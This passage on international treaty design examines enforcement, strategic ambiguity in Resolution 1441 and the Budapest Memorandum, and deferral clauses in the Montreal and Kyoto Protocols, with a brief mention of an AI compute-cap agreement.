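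They define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. To show why depth matters, they model two countries that would each set tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. If one cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a time. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating. A punishment lasting only two periods can sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even a permanent one cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern matches the table above, where a larger G requires a more certain or more severe response.

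Their historical evidence suggests that agreements that demand little need little enforcement. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number and allowed more missiles on submarines. The second would have let each side increase its total of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. In trade, by contrast, governments made retaliation much more automatic when they deepened their commitments by creating the World Trade Organization.

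The argument is weakened because a critic can call almost any well-kept treaty shallow in hindsight. Downs and colleagues concede that deep agreements without enforcement provisions exist. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of weapons in Europe, and the first strategic arms reduction treaty cut warheads by 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts may have been less demanding than they look, because the political system used as the baseline no longer exists. That may be so, but the missile treaty dates from 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

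Chayes and Chayes's argument has a different weakness. Their claim that wilful breaches are rare rests mostly on general familiarity with foreign affairs. They accept that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and they offer their view of states as a useful assumption rather than a finding. The claim fits badly with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, which caused real confusion about Japanese building on Pacific islands. But it set the size of warships in tons, and Japan and Italy each still built a cruiser about 20 per cent larger than announced. American officials knew of some Japanese violations, or at least suspected them, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively, so r in the condition was low even when detection had succeeded.

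The rules on oil pollution from tankers show why cases seldom settle the argument. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, with little success. They then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance was almost perfect. Scholars who favour managing compliance over punishing breaches credit the new rule's greater transparency, since a missing tank is easier to detect than a discharge at sea. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty, because ports could detain an offending ship at a cost of about $20,000 a day. The change raised d, r and S together, so the outcome cannot show which mattered most.

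Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas, which negotiators cannot write into a treaty, have done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

For a drafter, the two positions conflict less than the debate suggests. Both give reasons to define the required conduct clearly, since unclear duties produce honest mistakes as well as excuses. They differ over whether to specify the penalty, and the answer depends largely on the agreement's depth, meaning how much it requires members to change their behavior. If an agreement mostly records what its members already intended to do, leaving the penalty open does little harm, and the negotiators may do better to spend their time on technical help. If it requires members to give up something they badly want, it needs a penalty that potential violators expect to face. Later research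 has tested parts of this argument statistically.

### Members gained and compliance lost

A strict penalty does not deter states that stay outside the agreement. One rough way to account for this is to multiply the share of states that join by the share of members that comply.

| Clause | States that join | Members that comply | Joining and complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40 per cent | 90 per cent | 0.36 |
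| Unclear | 70 per cent | 50 per cent | 0.35 |

The two clauses do equally well when about 51 per cent of members comply with the unclear agreement (0.36 / 0.70 = 0.514). Nobody can forecast compliance to within a point or two, so these figures give no real reason to prefer either clause.

The states that would have accepted the clear clause make up 40 per cent of the total. If 90 per cent of them still complied under the unclear clause, the agreement would still score 0.36 even if every additional member cheated. It can score lower only if the open wording makes some of these original states less likely to comply. A drafter should therefore ask how the most committed states will behave if they see others cheat without consequences. They may keep complying if they joined for their own reasons, but their compliance is likely to fall if each complies only because the others do.

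The calculation leaves out several other things:

- **Size.** It counts every state equally. If one country holds half of the world's stock of a chemical, its membership may matter more than that of fifty others.
- **What states would have done anyway.** A state that never wanted the chemical counts as a success, although the treaty did not change its behaviour.
- **Depth.** A clear clause may let its smaller membership agree on much larger cuts.
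- **Harm from a single violator.** If one state can spoil the result for everyone, for example by releasing a contagious pathogen, then 90 per cent compliance may be little better than 50.
- **Time.** Members can tighten an unclear agreement later, and states that rejected a clear one can join once it has proved itself.

Extra signatures may also be worth less than they seem. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that some states joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of obeying them. Downs and colleagues suggest keeping out states likely to cheat often, so that the rest can set higher standards and enforce them. That would mean choosing between a demanding agreement and one with many members, though Downs and colleagues write that they "do not know" whether states really have to make this choice.

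### Leaving out terms that could be enforced

Economists usually explain gaps in contracts by the cost of writing everything down or by people's inability to foresee every event. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that a well-designed contract can also contain gaps. If some of what one party promises cannot be verified, it is often best for both parties to leave other conduct out of the contract, even when that conduct could be verified.

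Sanga (2017), in a paper also called *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, explains the idea with an example. A deal is worth making only if one party does *a*, *b* and *c* and the other does *x*, *y* and *z*, but no court can tell whether the second party has done *x*. If the contract requires everything else, the second party can skip *x* and still insist on *a*, *b* and *c*, so the first party refuses the deal. A weaker contract that also omits *a* makes the deal possible, because the first party can withhold *a* unless it sees that the other has done *x*.

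Suppose members of the chemical treaty who stay below the cap receive deliveries of a related industrial product. Inspectors can measure a member's stock, and anyone can count deliveries, but nobody can prove that a member answered the inspectors' questions frankly. If the treaty guarantees deliveries to every member below the cap, a government can evade the inspectors' questions and still demand its full share. If the treaty instead leaves deliveries to the supplier's discretion, the supplier can slow them until the government answers more frankly.

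Leaving enforcement open works only under certain conditions. In the original theory, the parties must act in sequence, so that one can respond to what the other has done. The two actions must also be complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile. Sanga extends the argument to repeated dealings and finds that the parties must value the future moderately. Very patient parties can rely on their continuing relationship without a contract, while very impatient ones will cheat whatever its terms. He also found patterns consistent with the theory in executives' employment contracts.

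The theory fits treaties imperfectly because it assumes that a court will enforce whatever the contract specifies, and states seldom have such a court. Discretion also helps only if its holder uses it well. A supplier might withhold deliveries to win an unrelated concession, or keep sending them to an evasive ally. If several states supply the product, each may leave it to the others to risk a quarrel.

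In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan explore the possibility that too much outside enforcement of a treaty weakens the parties' own willingness to cooperate. The evidence they cite comes from contracts between individuals, so extending the effect to governments remains a conjecture.

Despite its name, strategic ambiguity in this sense does not require wording with two readings. The supplier's threat works only if the other government knows that the supplier may withhold deliveries. If that government reads the treaty as guaranteeing deliveries, it has no reason to be frank with the inspectors and will treat any delay as a breach. To get the benefit that Bernheim and Whinston describe, a drafter should state the discretion openly, for example with "may suspend deliveries if it considers a member's answers to inspectors incomplete".

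## Wording a text that each side can read its own way

Drafters can state a discretion openly only if the parties agree that it exists. In the autumn of 2002, members of the UN Security Council disagreed about whether the United States and Britain could decide for themselves to use force against Iraq. On 8 November, they voted 15 to 0 for Resolution 1441, whose wording fitted either answer, and in March 2003 each side cited it to support its own view of the invasion. The members had bargained over the text for eight weeks, much as states bargain over a treaty, although a Security Council resolution is not a treaty, because the Council imposes it, and Iraq had no say in the wording. A later British inquiry published an unusually full record of what the members said in private.

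### How the drafts of Resolution 1441 changed

The dispute went back to the Gulf War. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Resolution 678 authorised UN members to use "all necessary means" to drive it out and restore peace in the region. Resolution 687 of 1991 set the ceasefire terms, which required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and had not returned by September 2002. That month, President George W. Bush warned the UN that it would become irrelevant if the Council did not act.

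*Development of UK Strategy and Options, September to November 2002*, a section of the Iraq Inquiry's 2016 report, covers the negotiation of Security Council Resolution 1441. France and Russia insisted that nobody should use force without a specific decision of the Council. The United States believed it already had the right to act and refused to accept that it needed one. Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador to the UN, later called these positions "irreconcilable". The Inquiry found that the members reached agreement by leaving three points deliberately ambiguous: what level of non-compliance would be a material breach, who would determine that, and whether a second resolution was needed before anyone used force.

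The question of a second resolution became urgent first. The early American and British draft contained the phrase "all necessary means", which the Council usually uses to authorise war. On 16 October, the United States dropped the phrase and proposed a clause under which the Council, after a report of a breach, would "convene immediately" to "consider the situation and the need for full compliance" with its resolutions. This clause became paragraph 12 almost unchanged.

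The French foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, preferred "decide" to "consider". He told his British counterpart, Jack Straw, that he accepted the need for some ambiguity, but he also wanted the Council to consider "any necessary measures". Straw replied that in English political language "consider" was an active verb that implied a later decision, and that "need" should be read as covering measures. He said the Americans accepted that a further meeting implied a second resolution but could not agree to language requiring one. He added that France could give its own interpretation when it voted. Five months later, the British government cited the word "consider" as evidence that no further decision was necessary.

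Who would determine a breach depended on a few words in paragraph 4. The October draft declared that false statements and failures to comply "shall constitute" a further material breach. France suspected a hidden trigger, since a government could claim that the breach existed before the Council had met. On 2 November, France proposed that such conduct would be a breach "when assessed by the Security Council", which meant there would be no breach until the Council found one. The United States proposed instead that it would be a breach "and will be reported to the Security Council for assessment". China's ambassador said he was not clear what "assessment" meant in Chinese. The American wording prevailed. Under it, the breach may already exist when the report arrives, and the Council might be assessing only how serious it is.

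The last argument was over the word "or" in the draft of 6 November, which sent breaches to the Council under "paragraphs 11 or 12". Paragraph 11 required the inspectors to report Iraqi failures, and the French ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, objected that "or" might let a government report a breach in their place. The sponsors changed it to "and", but on the same day London told its diplomats to keep a different "or" in paragraph 12, so that a government could still make a report. The sponsors also replaced "restore" with "secure" in a phrase about international peace, because Russia doubted that peace needed restoring. According to press reports collected in Craig Scott's *Postscript on "The Serious Consequences of Word Games"* (2010), these small changes persuaded President Vladimir Putin to support the text.

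The level of non-compliance received less attention. Paragraph 4 refers to "false statements or omissions" in Iraq's weapons declaration "and failure" to comply and cooperate. This can mean that either is enough or that both are necessary. Shortly before the vote, the American ambassador, John Negroponte, told the other permanent members that an omission alone would not be a material breach. Greenstock had suggested that inspectors should report only "systematic interference" with their work, but the final text has "any interference". Straw told Parliament that "material breach" needed no definition because it was a familiar term in international law, but the law of treaties defines it using the vague word "essential".

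### Agreeing that there was no automaticity

All fifteen members explained their votes. Comparing the text with their statements and with Bush's remarks the same day makes the differences easy to see.

| Open point | Wording adopted | A reading that favoured the sponsors | A reading that favoured the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a material breach? | False statements or omissions "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply" | Bush: "Any Iraqi non-compliance is serious" | Ireland: the violation of a provision essential to the purpose |
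| Who determines it? | "will be reported to the Council for assessment" | United States: a member state can report a breach, as the inspectors can | China, France and Russia: the inspectors report and the Council takes a position |
| Is a second resolution necessary? | The Council meets "to consider the situation" | United States: if the Council fails to act, states may still enforce its resolutions | Mexico: force requires the Council's "prior explicit authorization" |

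The headline of UN News' *Security Council members say new Iraq measure contains no automatic triggers* (2002) gives the one point on which the members seemed to agree. Negroponte said the resolution had no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity". Greenstock said that after a further breach the matter would return to the Council "for discussion", and that Britain would then expect the Council "to meet its responsibilities". China, France and Russia said in a joint statement that the resolution "excludes any automaticity in the use of force".

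The United States and Mexico meant different things when they denied that the resolution was automatic. Automaticity means that no further decision is needed, but nobody had said whose decision that would be. The United States thought it was enough for the Council to hold a discussion before Washington decided, while Mexico thought the Council itself had to decide. Both denials were truthful, so they reassured the doubtful members without settling who would decide.

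Only Mexico said outright that force would need the Council's explicit authorisation, although Ireland came close. France and Russia, which had fought hardest for that rule, were vaguer, and explanations for this differ. Greenstock told the Inquiry that they could hardly claim to have won language they had failed to negotiate. John Holmes, then British ambassador in Paris, thought that France did not want to establish that only the Council could ever authorise force. Scott suggests that Iraq was the main audience for these statements. On that view, publicly promising another vote would have weakened the threat.

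Levitte welcomed the disappearance of "all ambiguity" about the Council's control, but Holmes recalled that "everybody knew that this was ambiguous". The evidence that the ambiguity was deliberate is about as strong as such evidence gets, and includes a rejected French draft, telegrams written within a day of the conversations they describe, and testimony from several officials. Most of it is British, so it shows what British diplomats understood the French to have accepted.

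### How each side used the text in 2003

Britain had agreed to the wording without settling what it meant. On 22 October, the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, told Prime Minister Tony Blair that the draft then under discussion would not on its own authorise military action. Ministers did not seek his views again until 7 November. By then, negotiators had added the words "for assessment". He later said that these words "caused me much difficulty" and that he would probably have tried to remove them. The Inquiry saw no evidence that anyone had sent a record of his concerns to the British diplomats in New York. A delegation that intends to rely on its own reading of an ambiguous clause should get its lawyers' opinion of that reading before accepting the clause.

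In early 2003, Britain tried and failed to get the second resolution. According to a press report that Byers cites, Levitte had advised the White House in late February not to try. He reportedly said that the legality of going to war would be hazy if the Americans didn't ask for another resolution, but that the war would clearly be illegal if they asked and failed. James Rubin, a former American official, similarly says that France told Washington to rely on its own interpretation. These reports are second-hand, but they fit what France had accepted in October.

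The British government argued publicly that Resolution 678 had authorised force and that the 1991 ceasefire had suspended that authority without ending it. A material breach of the ceasefire revived that authority. Resolution 1441 found Iraq in breach and gave it a "final opportunity", which the government said Iraq had failed to take. On this argument, the Council had to discuss the failure but did not have to authorise force again.

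Opponents replied that the ceasefire had ended the old authority to use force, and that individual states could not revive it because the ceasefire was an agreement between the Council and Iraq. Resolution 1441 declared a breach but attached no legal consequence to it, and it omitted the words "all necessary means". Its sponsors themselves had denied that it authorized force automatically. In February, France, Germany and Russia had also used the resolution to argue for continuing inspections, saying that the possibilities it offered had not been fully explored.

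No court had jurisdiction to choose between these arguments. Byers thinks both are plausible and traces them partly to two methods of interpretation. Lawyers using the purposive method give weight to the Council's aims, which makes it easier to find implied permission to enforce its demands. Those using the stricter method presume that the Council has not authorised force unless it clearly says so, since the target state never consented to the text. Byers prefers the stricter method but says American and British lawyers used the purposive one.

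The British record complicates this explanation. Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, is Byers's example of a purposive interpreter, yet two days before the vote he advised Straw that the resolution neither authorised force nor revived the 1990 authority to use it. He added that a veto, or a lack of votes, would leave Britain with nothing to cite. So a lawyer could favour the purposive method in general and still reject his government's eventual reading. The choice of method probably explains less of the disagreement than Byers suggests, and the governments' aims explain more.

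### Damage control or a licence

Byers defends the ambiguity as "legal damage control". If the Council had passed nothing, the United States might have justified the war as pre-emptive self-defence against a threat that was not yet imminent. Wide support for that claim could have changed the customary law on force, and even without it the claim would have weakened the rule. Resolution 1441 instead gave Washington and London a case based on the Council's own decisions. Opponents could still object, inspectors returned, and there was some chance that Iraq would comply.

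This defence depends on how other states would have reacted to a war without a resolution, which nobody can know. Byers also admits that ambiguity has drawbacks. It leaves powerful states more room to promote their own reading of the law. After the invasion, the Council worded its next resolutions on Iraq very tightly so that no one could present them as retroactive approval. Byers takes this as a sign that members had become more cautious about language. He returned to the subject in 2021 in *Still agreeing to disagree*.

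In an article published a week before the vote, Scott warned that the United States and Britain might treat the phrase "serious consequences" as UN endorsement of a war. He argued that a resolution's meaning depends partly on what governments say about it, so states that opposed a war should publicly declare what the text did not permit. He predicted that China might join France and Russia in such a statement.

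They did make a joint statement, but it did not include the sentence Scott's advice required. It said that the Council would "take a position" on a report of Iraqi failure, but not whether states could act if the Council took none. Scott later declined to say whether the statements had settled the legal question. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has said that interpreters of a resolution should consider its terms, the discussions that led to it and the surrounding circumstances, but it did not rank them.

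Byers and Scott disagree mainly about what the ambiguous wording changed. If the United States was going to invade anyway, Byers is right that an arguable legal case did less harm to the rules than an openly new doctrine. But Britain needed legal cover, and its military and political support mattered to Washington. If a clearer text would have kept Britain out or delayed the invasion, Scott's warning is more persuasive. The Inquiry's account supports part of each view. Blair had repeatedly assured Bush that Britain would act even if the Council did not, yet his own lawyers were telling ministers they could not take the legal basis for granted.

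### What Ukraine asked for in 1994 and what it received

In the negotiations that led to the Budapest Memorandum, Ukraine wanted its partners to take on an obligation to protect it, and they were reluctant to do so. Ukraine had inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia pressed it to give up the weapons and join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state. If it refused, it risked isolation and further damage to its struggling economy. Ukraine asked for compensation and legally binding security guarantees. It had good reason to worry about its security, since the Russian parliament had claimed the Ukrainian port of Sevastopol, in Crimea, in 1993.

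Compensation proved easier to arrange. As Soldatenko (2023), in *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28*, describes, Russia provided nuclear fuel and wrote off energy debts, and the United States helped to pay for disarmament. But neither country would accept American guarantees to former Soviet republics like those that the United States gives its allies. In December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia instead signed a memorandum with Ukraine in which they promised:

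- to respect its independence, sovereignty and "existing borders", and not to use economic coercion against it;
- to refrain from the threat or use of force against it;
- not to use nuclear weapons against it, with an exception for certain attacks, and to seek immediate Security Council action if it became the victim of nuclear aggression;
- to consult one another if a situation "raises a question" about these commitments.

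Most of this repeated promises that the three powers had already made elsewhere, but Ukraine won two additions. Russia had previously recognised Ukraine's borders only within the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose grouping of former Soviet republics, and now recognised them without that condition. The duty to consult was also new.

The memorandum leaves most enforcement questions open. It does not specify who decides whether a signatory has broken a promise. The threshold for consultation is low, but consultation is the only response required, and it has no deadline. The promise to go to the Security Council does not cover an invasion with conventional weapons, and Russia has a veto there anyway. American negotiators said orally that the United States would take a strong interest and respond if Russia broke the agreement. Steven Pifer, one of those negotiators, later said that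 the response should include military assistance, but that the parties had not discussed the details.

### Assurances and guarantees

The English text of the memorandum offers "security assurances", while the Ukrainian and Russian texts use words that mean "guarantees". Governments usually keep "guarantee" for strong commitments, such as those in a military alliance. But the word alone does not create a duty to fight, and an "assurance" can be strong too, as when Richard Nixon gave South Vietnam "absolute assurances" of severe American retaliation. The action that the rest of the text requires matters most, and the Ukrainian word made the promise sound stronger without requiring any further action.

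Some writers explain the difference by saying that the two words are synonyms in Ukrainian and Russian. Soldatenko rejects this because both languages have closer equivalents of "assurances". He thinks the signatories probably chose different terms to create ambiguity, and he points to other signs of this intent. The Ukrainian text "enters into force upon signature", which is typical of a treaty, while the English and Russian texts only "become applicable". "Memorandum" can describe either a treaty or a political understanding. The signatories also left out the usual statement of whether the document was binding.

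Ukraine's parliament was not satisfied with the label "memorandum". One complaint was that the word meant "we sat, chatted, and that's it". When parliament approved joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it replaced "memorandum" with "international legal document" and made its approval depend on security guarantees in such a document. The American side wanted only political commitments and, by Pifer's account, told the others so. Ukraine could therefore treat the document as a treaty, while its partners could still call it a political deal.

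This explanation is persuasive, but the evidence is thinner than for Resolution 1441. Soldatenko infers the intention largely from the three texts and from negotiators' later recollections. If the Americans explained their position openly, the negotiators knew that they disagreed. But members of the Ukrainian parliament may not have understood how little the English text promised. Soldatenko thinks they would probably have refused the word "assurances", so the wording may have worked partly by giving them a false impression.

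### How governments invoked the memorandum

The consultation clause had some success before the larger crises. Oleksandr Chalyi, a former Ukrainian diplomat, says talks under it helped end a dispute with Russia over Tuzla Island in 2003.

After Russia attacked in 2014, Ukraine asked the UN to register the Budapest Memorandum as a treaty, which it did that October. Registration does not turn a political document into a treaty. But the United States and Britain did not object, and in another case the International Court of Justice counted a long absence of objections in favour of a document being binding. Russia called the memorandum a "political declaration" that created no new legal obligations.

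Ukraine had not always argued that the memorandum was binding. In 2010 its parliament called the commitments "political obligations" when asking for stronger protection. This supported its request, and reading the memorandum as a treaty later helped to show how serious Russia's breach was. American officials mostly avoided choosing between the two readings. After the full invasion of 2022, a reporter asked Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, whether the United States had "legal obligations" under the memorandum. He replied only that the country stood behind the support expressed there. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, however, told the Senate that the United States had a "formal obligation to support Ukraine".

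Soldatenko argues that the ambiguity made the deal possible and that the result was "better than nothing". Ukraine can point to an explicit exchange of nuclear weapons for promises of security, which strengthens its case for military aid and for isolating Russia. He also notes that the memorandum neither obliges Ukraine to stay neutral nor limits the help other states may give it. A more detailed text might have included such terms, and Russia could have used them against Ukraine's supporters.

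The opposing case is that Ukraine gave up its weapons, a step it could not easily reverse, in return for promises whose value depended on future governments. Andriy Yermak, then head of the Ukrainian president's office, called the document "ill-fated" and said there should be "no more Budapest Memorandums". Ukraine has since asked for binding guarantees strong enough to deter and repel an attack. The ambiguity may also have weakened the disarmament bargain. If the memorandum was not the legal document that parliament had demanded, Ukraine's consent to the Non-Proliferation Treaty was arguably defective.

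Both arguments can give too much importance to legal status. Russia's promise not to use force was already binding under the UN Charter, and everyone could see that Russia had broken it. Detection was certain, so the deterrence condition depended on how likely and how severe a response would be. Making the memorandum a treaty would have made a breach somewhat more damaging for Russia, because it would have been harder to excuse, but the parties would have had the same duty to consult. Ukraine was exposed mainly because nobody had promised to do anything specific if Russia invaded.

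### Who gained, and whether clearer wording was available

The United States and Britain gained most when the wording on Iraq was tested. They had the forces to act on their reading, and either could veto any Security Council resolution against the invasion. France and Russia kept a respectable legal argument but failed to prevent the war. In the case of Ukraine, Russia could act alone, while Ukraine depended on others. The United States and Britain could decide how much support to give, since the text set no minimum that Ukraine could demand.

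Which state had the advantage depended on what the parties had left unclear. Ambiguity about whether a state *may* respond favors a state that wants to respond and has the means, while ambiguity about whether it *must* respond favors a state that would rather do less. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, but a drafter can ask which government will have to persuade another to act under an open clause, since that government is the most likely to regret leaving it open.

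Resolution 1441 had two clear alternatives, but neither was acceptable to all the permanent members. Straw told the Inquiry that a text simply requiring another resolution could have passed in a week, but the United States would not accept it. China, France and Russia would not accept one that authorised force in advance. British officials suggested agreeing privately on the wording of a second resolution and keeping it ready for use. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, doubted this would work because France or Russia could still "quibble" over whether a violation was serious enough. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal dealt with the veto more directly, by making sanctions return unless the Council voted to prevent it.

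The members could also have decided not to pass a resolution, since the inspectors did not need a new one to return and Iraq had agreed in principle to admit them. But the inspectors would then have worked under weaker rules, and Rice said that the United States was ready to go to war alone. Greenstock, who helped to write the compromise, told the Inquiry that diplomacy had been "too clever for its own good".

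In Budapest, the unambiguous alternatives were a binding guarantee, which the United States and Russia rejected, and an openly political document, which Ukraine's parliament would probably have rejected. There were more possible compromises between the two than there had been over Iraq. The signatories could have left the legal status open and still listed what the United States and Britain would supply if Russia attacked, or set a deadline for consultations. The United States and Britain might have refused, but nothing in Soldatenko's account suggests that anyone asked them.

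## Postponing enforcement to a later decision

Governments that cannot agree on a penalty can admit this and promise to settle the matter later, rather than hide their disagreement in the wording. A deferral clause gives states that want a penalty the right to raise the subject again, and it lets states that oppose one join the agreement first and argue against the penalty later.

### The parts of a deferral clause

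A complete deferral clause has five parts:

1. the subject left open
2. the body that must settle it
3. the deadline
4. the voting rule, including whether each state must also ratify the result
5. the default, meaning what applies until the body decides, or if it never does

The clause in the chemical cap example was "The parties shall agree on measures against a party in breach at their first annual meeting." It covers the first three parts and omits the other two. Without a voting rule, states usually decide by consensus, so a single objector can block every proposal. If the meeting ends without agreement, it is hard to accuse any party of breaking the treaty, because each can say that it attended and negotiated, and no state can reach an agreement alone.

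A deadline can be a calendar date or an event, such as the first meeting of a treaty's parties. That meeting happens only after enough states have ratified the treaty, which may take years.

The voting rule matters most when the clause requires an amendment. A meeting can often take an ordinary decision in an afternoon, but an amendment usually needs a vote and then ratification by a large share of the parties. It also usually binds only the parties that ratify it, so a government that expects to break a rule can avoid the penalty by not ratifying.

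The default that applies until the parties agree on a penalty determines who gains from delay. Suppose a government rates no penalty at 10, a moderate penalty at 6, and an automatic loss of its deliveries at 2. It will reject the moderate penalty at every meeting if the default is no penalty, but vote for it at the first meeting if the default is that its deliveries stop.

Some proposals for AI raise the same problem. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement to cap the computing power used to train an AI system, and recommends a fixed period after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for relaxing the cap. If that organisation became deadlocked, keeping the cap in force would suit the governments most worried about AI, while letting the cap lapse would suit those most eager to build AI.

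### Article 8 of the Montreal Protocol

Governments completed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 without deciding how to treat members that broke it. Late in the talks, the United States had proposed an elaborate procedure based on a review of other treaties. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) reports that some European participants saw this as a tactic to clutter the agenda at the last minute. The negotiators had neither the time nor the consensus to work out the details, so they wrote a single sentence. *Article 8*, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), provides that the parties "at their first meeting, shall consider and approve" procedures for determining non-compliance and for dealing with parties that fail to comply.

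The article contains no default rule for the period before the parties acted. During that period, a state with a complaint could use the dispute procedure in the 1985 ozone convention. This option was of little use, since Victor found that states had never invoked such a procedure under any multilateral environmental agreement, despite many breaches.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol were due to approve a non-compliance procedure at their first meeting, in May 1989. Instead they adopted *Decision I/8*, which set up a working group of legal experts to prepare proposals for the second meeting. In June 1990 they adopted a procedure, but only "on an interim basis", as UNEP records, because Norway and others wanted a tougher one. They approved the final version in Copenhagen in November 1992, five years after signing the protocol and three and a half years late.

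The delay probably did little harm. The limits on chemicals began to take full effect only in 1994, so the procedure was ready before the parties most needed it. Drafters setting a deadline for an enforcement decision can likewise base it on when the duties become burdensome, which matters more than the date of the first meeting.

Most governments took little interest in designing the procedure, and Victor thinks it probably benefited from their "benign neglect". Australia and a few European participants led the work. The United States had proposed a procedure in 1987 but became less supportive of a strong one from 1990. The parties were then creating a fund to help developing countries comply, and American officials did not want a procedure that might find the United States in breach over its contributions. Some Latin American governments were also suspicious of a strict procedure. Victor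 concludes that the countries that were worried about their own compliance weakened the final procedure.

Postponing decisions about enforcement can make a fair procedure harder to agree on. When states sign a treaty, many do not know whether they will later accuse others or be accused, so they have a reason to accept a fair procedure. A few years later, some know they are likely to be accused, and they negotiate to protect themselves.

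The Montreal Protocol offers little support for the usual argument for waiting, which is that experience will improve the rules. The interim procedure set up an Implementation Committee in 1990, but the committee did so little in its first two years that the drafters of the final version had no real lessons to apply.

The final procedure gave the committee ten members, each representing a government. The committee investigates and makes recommendations, and the full meeting of the parties decides. *Annex V* to the report of the Copenhagen meeting lists three kinds of measure: assistance, cautions, and the suspension of rights under the protocol, including those on trade and finance. The list is "indicative", and the parties "might" take the measures on it, so they are permitted but not required to act. In *Decision IV/5*, the parties added that they were ultimately responsible for interpreting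 the protocol.

The committee still got some governments to report data. By the end of 1995, it had asked governments to explain 16 cases of persistent failure to report. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned brought some data to the meeting or sent it shortly before. The threat of losing money from the fund was used once, against Mauritania, and worked almost immediately. Victor thinks the committee improved reporting, but that the fund's payments mattered more for developing countries. UNEP's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations* shows that the committee was still working in 2025, when it told Armenia that the country had not supplied enough information to justify revising some of its figures.

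The negotiators did include some enforcement in the protocol itself, which restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with states that did not join. Victor considers this threat part of the reason so many countries joined. Governments evidently found it easier to agree on a measure against outsiders than on penalties for themselves.

### Article 18 of the Kyoto Protocol

Ten years after Montreal, climate negotiators used a similar clause but added a condition. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, which supplements the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), set limits on the emissions of industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. Article 18 told the parties to approve "appropriate and effective procedures" on non-compliance at their first session. Its last sentence required an amendment for any procedures "entailing binding consequences".

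Under Article 20 of the protocol, an amendment needs consensus or, failing that, three quarters of the parties present and voting. It enters into force once three quarters of all the parties have accepted it, and then only for those that have. Requiring an amendment for binding penalties therefore gave each government a veto over their use against itself.

The parties agreed on the details of a compliance procedure at Marrakesh in November 2001. Brunnée (2003), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, describes it as the most elaborate compliance system yet developed under an environmental agreement, and the first to combine assistance and enforcement. But the protocol did not enter into force until February 2005, and the first session opened that November, almost eight years after the Kyoto conference.

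The parties still had to choose a legal form for the procedures. Under an earlier draft in the UNFCCC records, they would have adopted the procedures both as an ordinary decision and as an amendment. Saudi Arabia formally proposed an amendment in 2005. The president of the session proposed a compromise in UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005). The parties would adopt the procedures by ordinary decision, "without prejudice" to the question of an amendment, which they would aim to settle by December 2007. They accepted this proposal, meeting an obligation they had earlier deferred partly by deferring the decision on an amendment.

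The procedures are much more exact than Montreal's. A Compliance Committee has two branches of ten members each, one to advise governments and one to enforce. Members of the enforcement branch need legal experience and serve as individuals. The branch tries for consensus, but if that fails, a decision needs the support of three quarters of those voting, or eight members if all ten vote. It also needs a majority among members from the industrialised countries with emission limits and a majority among the rest.

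An ordinary case takes up to about 35 weeks if both sides use all the time allowed:

| Stage | Maximum time |
|---|---|
| Preliminary examination | 3 weeks |
| Written reply by the accused state | 10 weeks |
| Hearing | 4 weeks |
| Preliminary finding | 4 weeks |
| Further reply | 10 weeks |
| Final decision | 4 weeks |

The branch can extend these periods. A state found to have exceeded its emission limit can appeal to the full meeting of the parties, but only on the ground that it was denied due process. The finding stands during the appeal, and overturning it requires a three-quarters majority of the parties voting. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a large majority was needed to act against a violator.

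Under the Kyoto Protocol's compliance rules, a country that exceeds its emissions limit must submit a plan for returning to compliance, loses the right to sell emission allowances, and has 1.3 times the excess deducted from its allowance for the next period. The rules use "shall" for each of these consequences. But the parties adopted the rules by decision, and Article 18 of the Protocol required an amendment for any binding consequences. It is therefore debatable whether a state is legally obliged to accept the deduction.

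The most useful sanction, exclusion from emissions trading and the protocol's other market mechanisms, avoided this problem. Another 2005 text in the UNFCCC records made a country's access to these mechanisms depend on meeting the rules for measuring and reporting emissions. The parties' meeting could regulate access by ordinary decision, so it had less need of an amendment to make exclusion effective. In April 2008, the enforcement branch suspended Greece's access because of defects in its system for counting emissions. Greece corrected the defects and regained access that November. Bulgaria, Romania and several other countries later went through a similar process.

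The penalty for excess emissions was never properly tested. Canada was far above its limit, but it gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, before the committee could make a finding. Even for states that stayed, the deduction depended on the next period's limits, which governments had yet to negotiate. They agreed on those limits in December 2012, but the amendment containing them entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. Japan and Russia remained parties but accepted no limits for that period, so there was nothing to deduct from. The procedures leave the deduction rate for any later period to another amendment.

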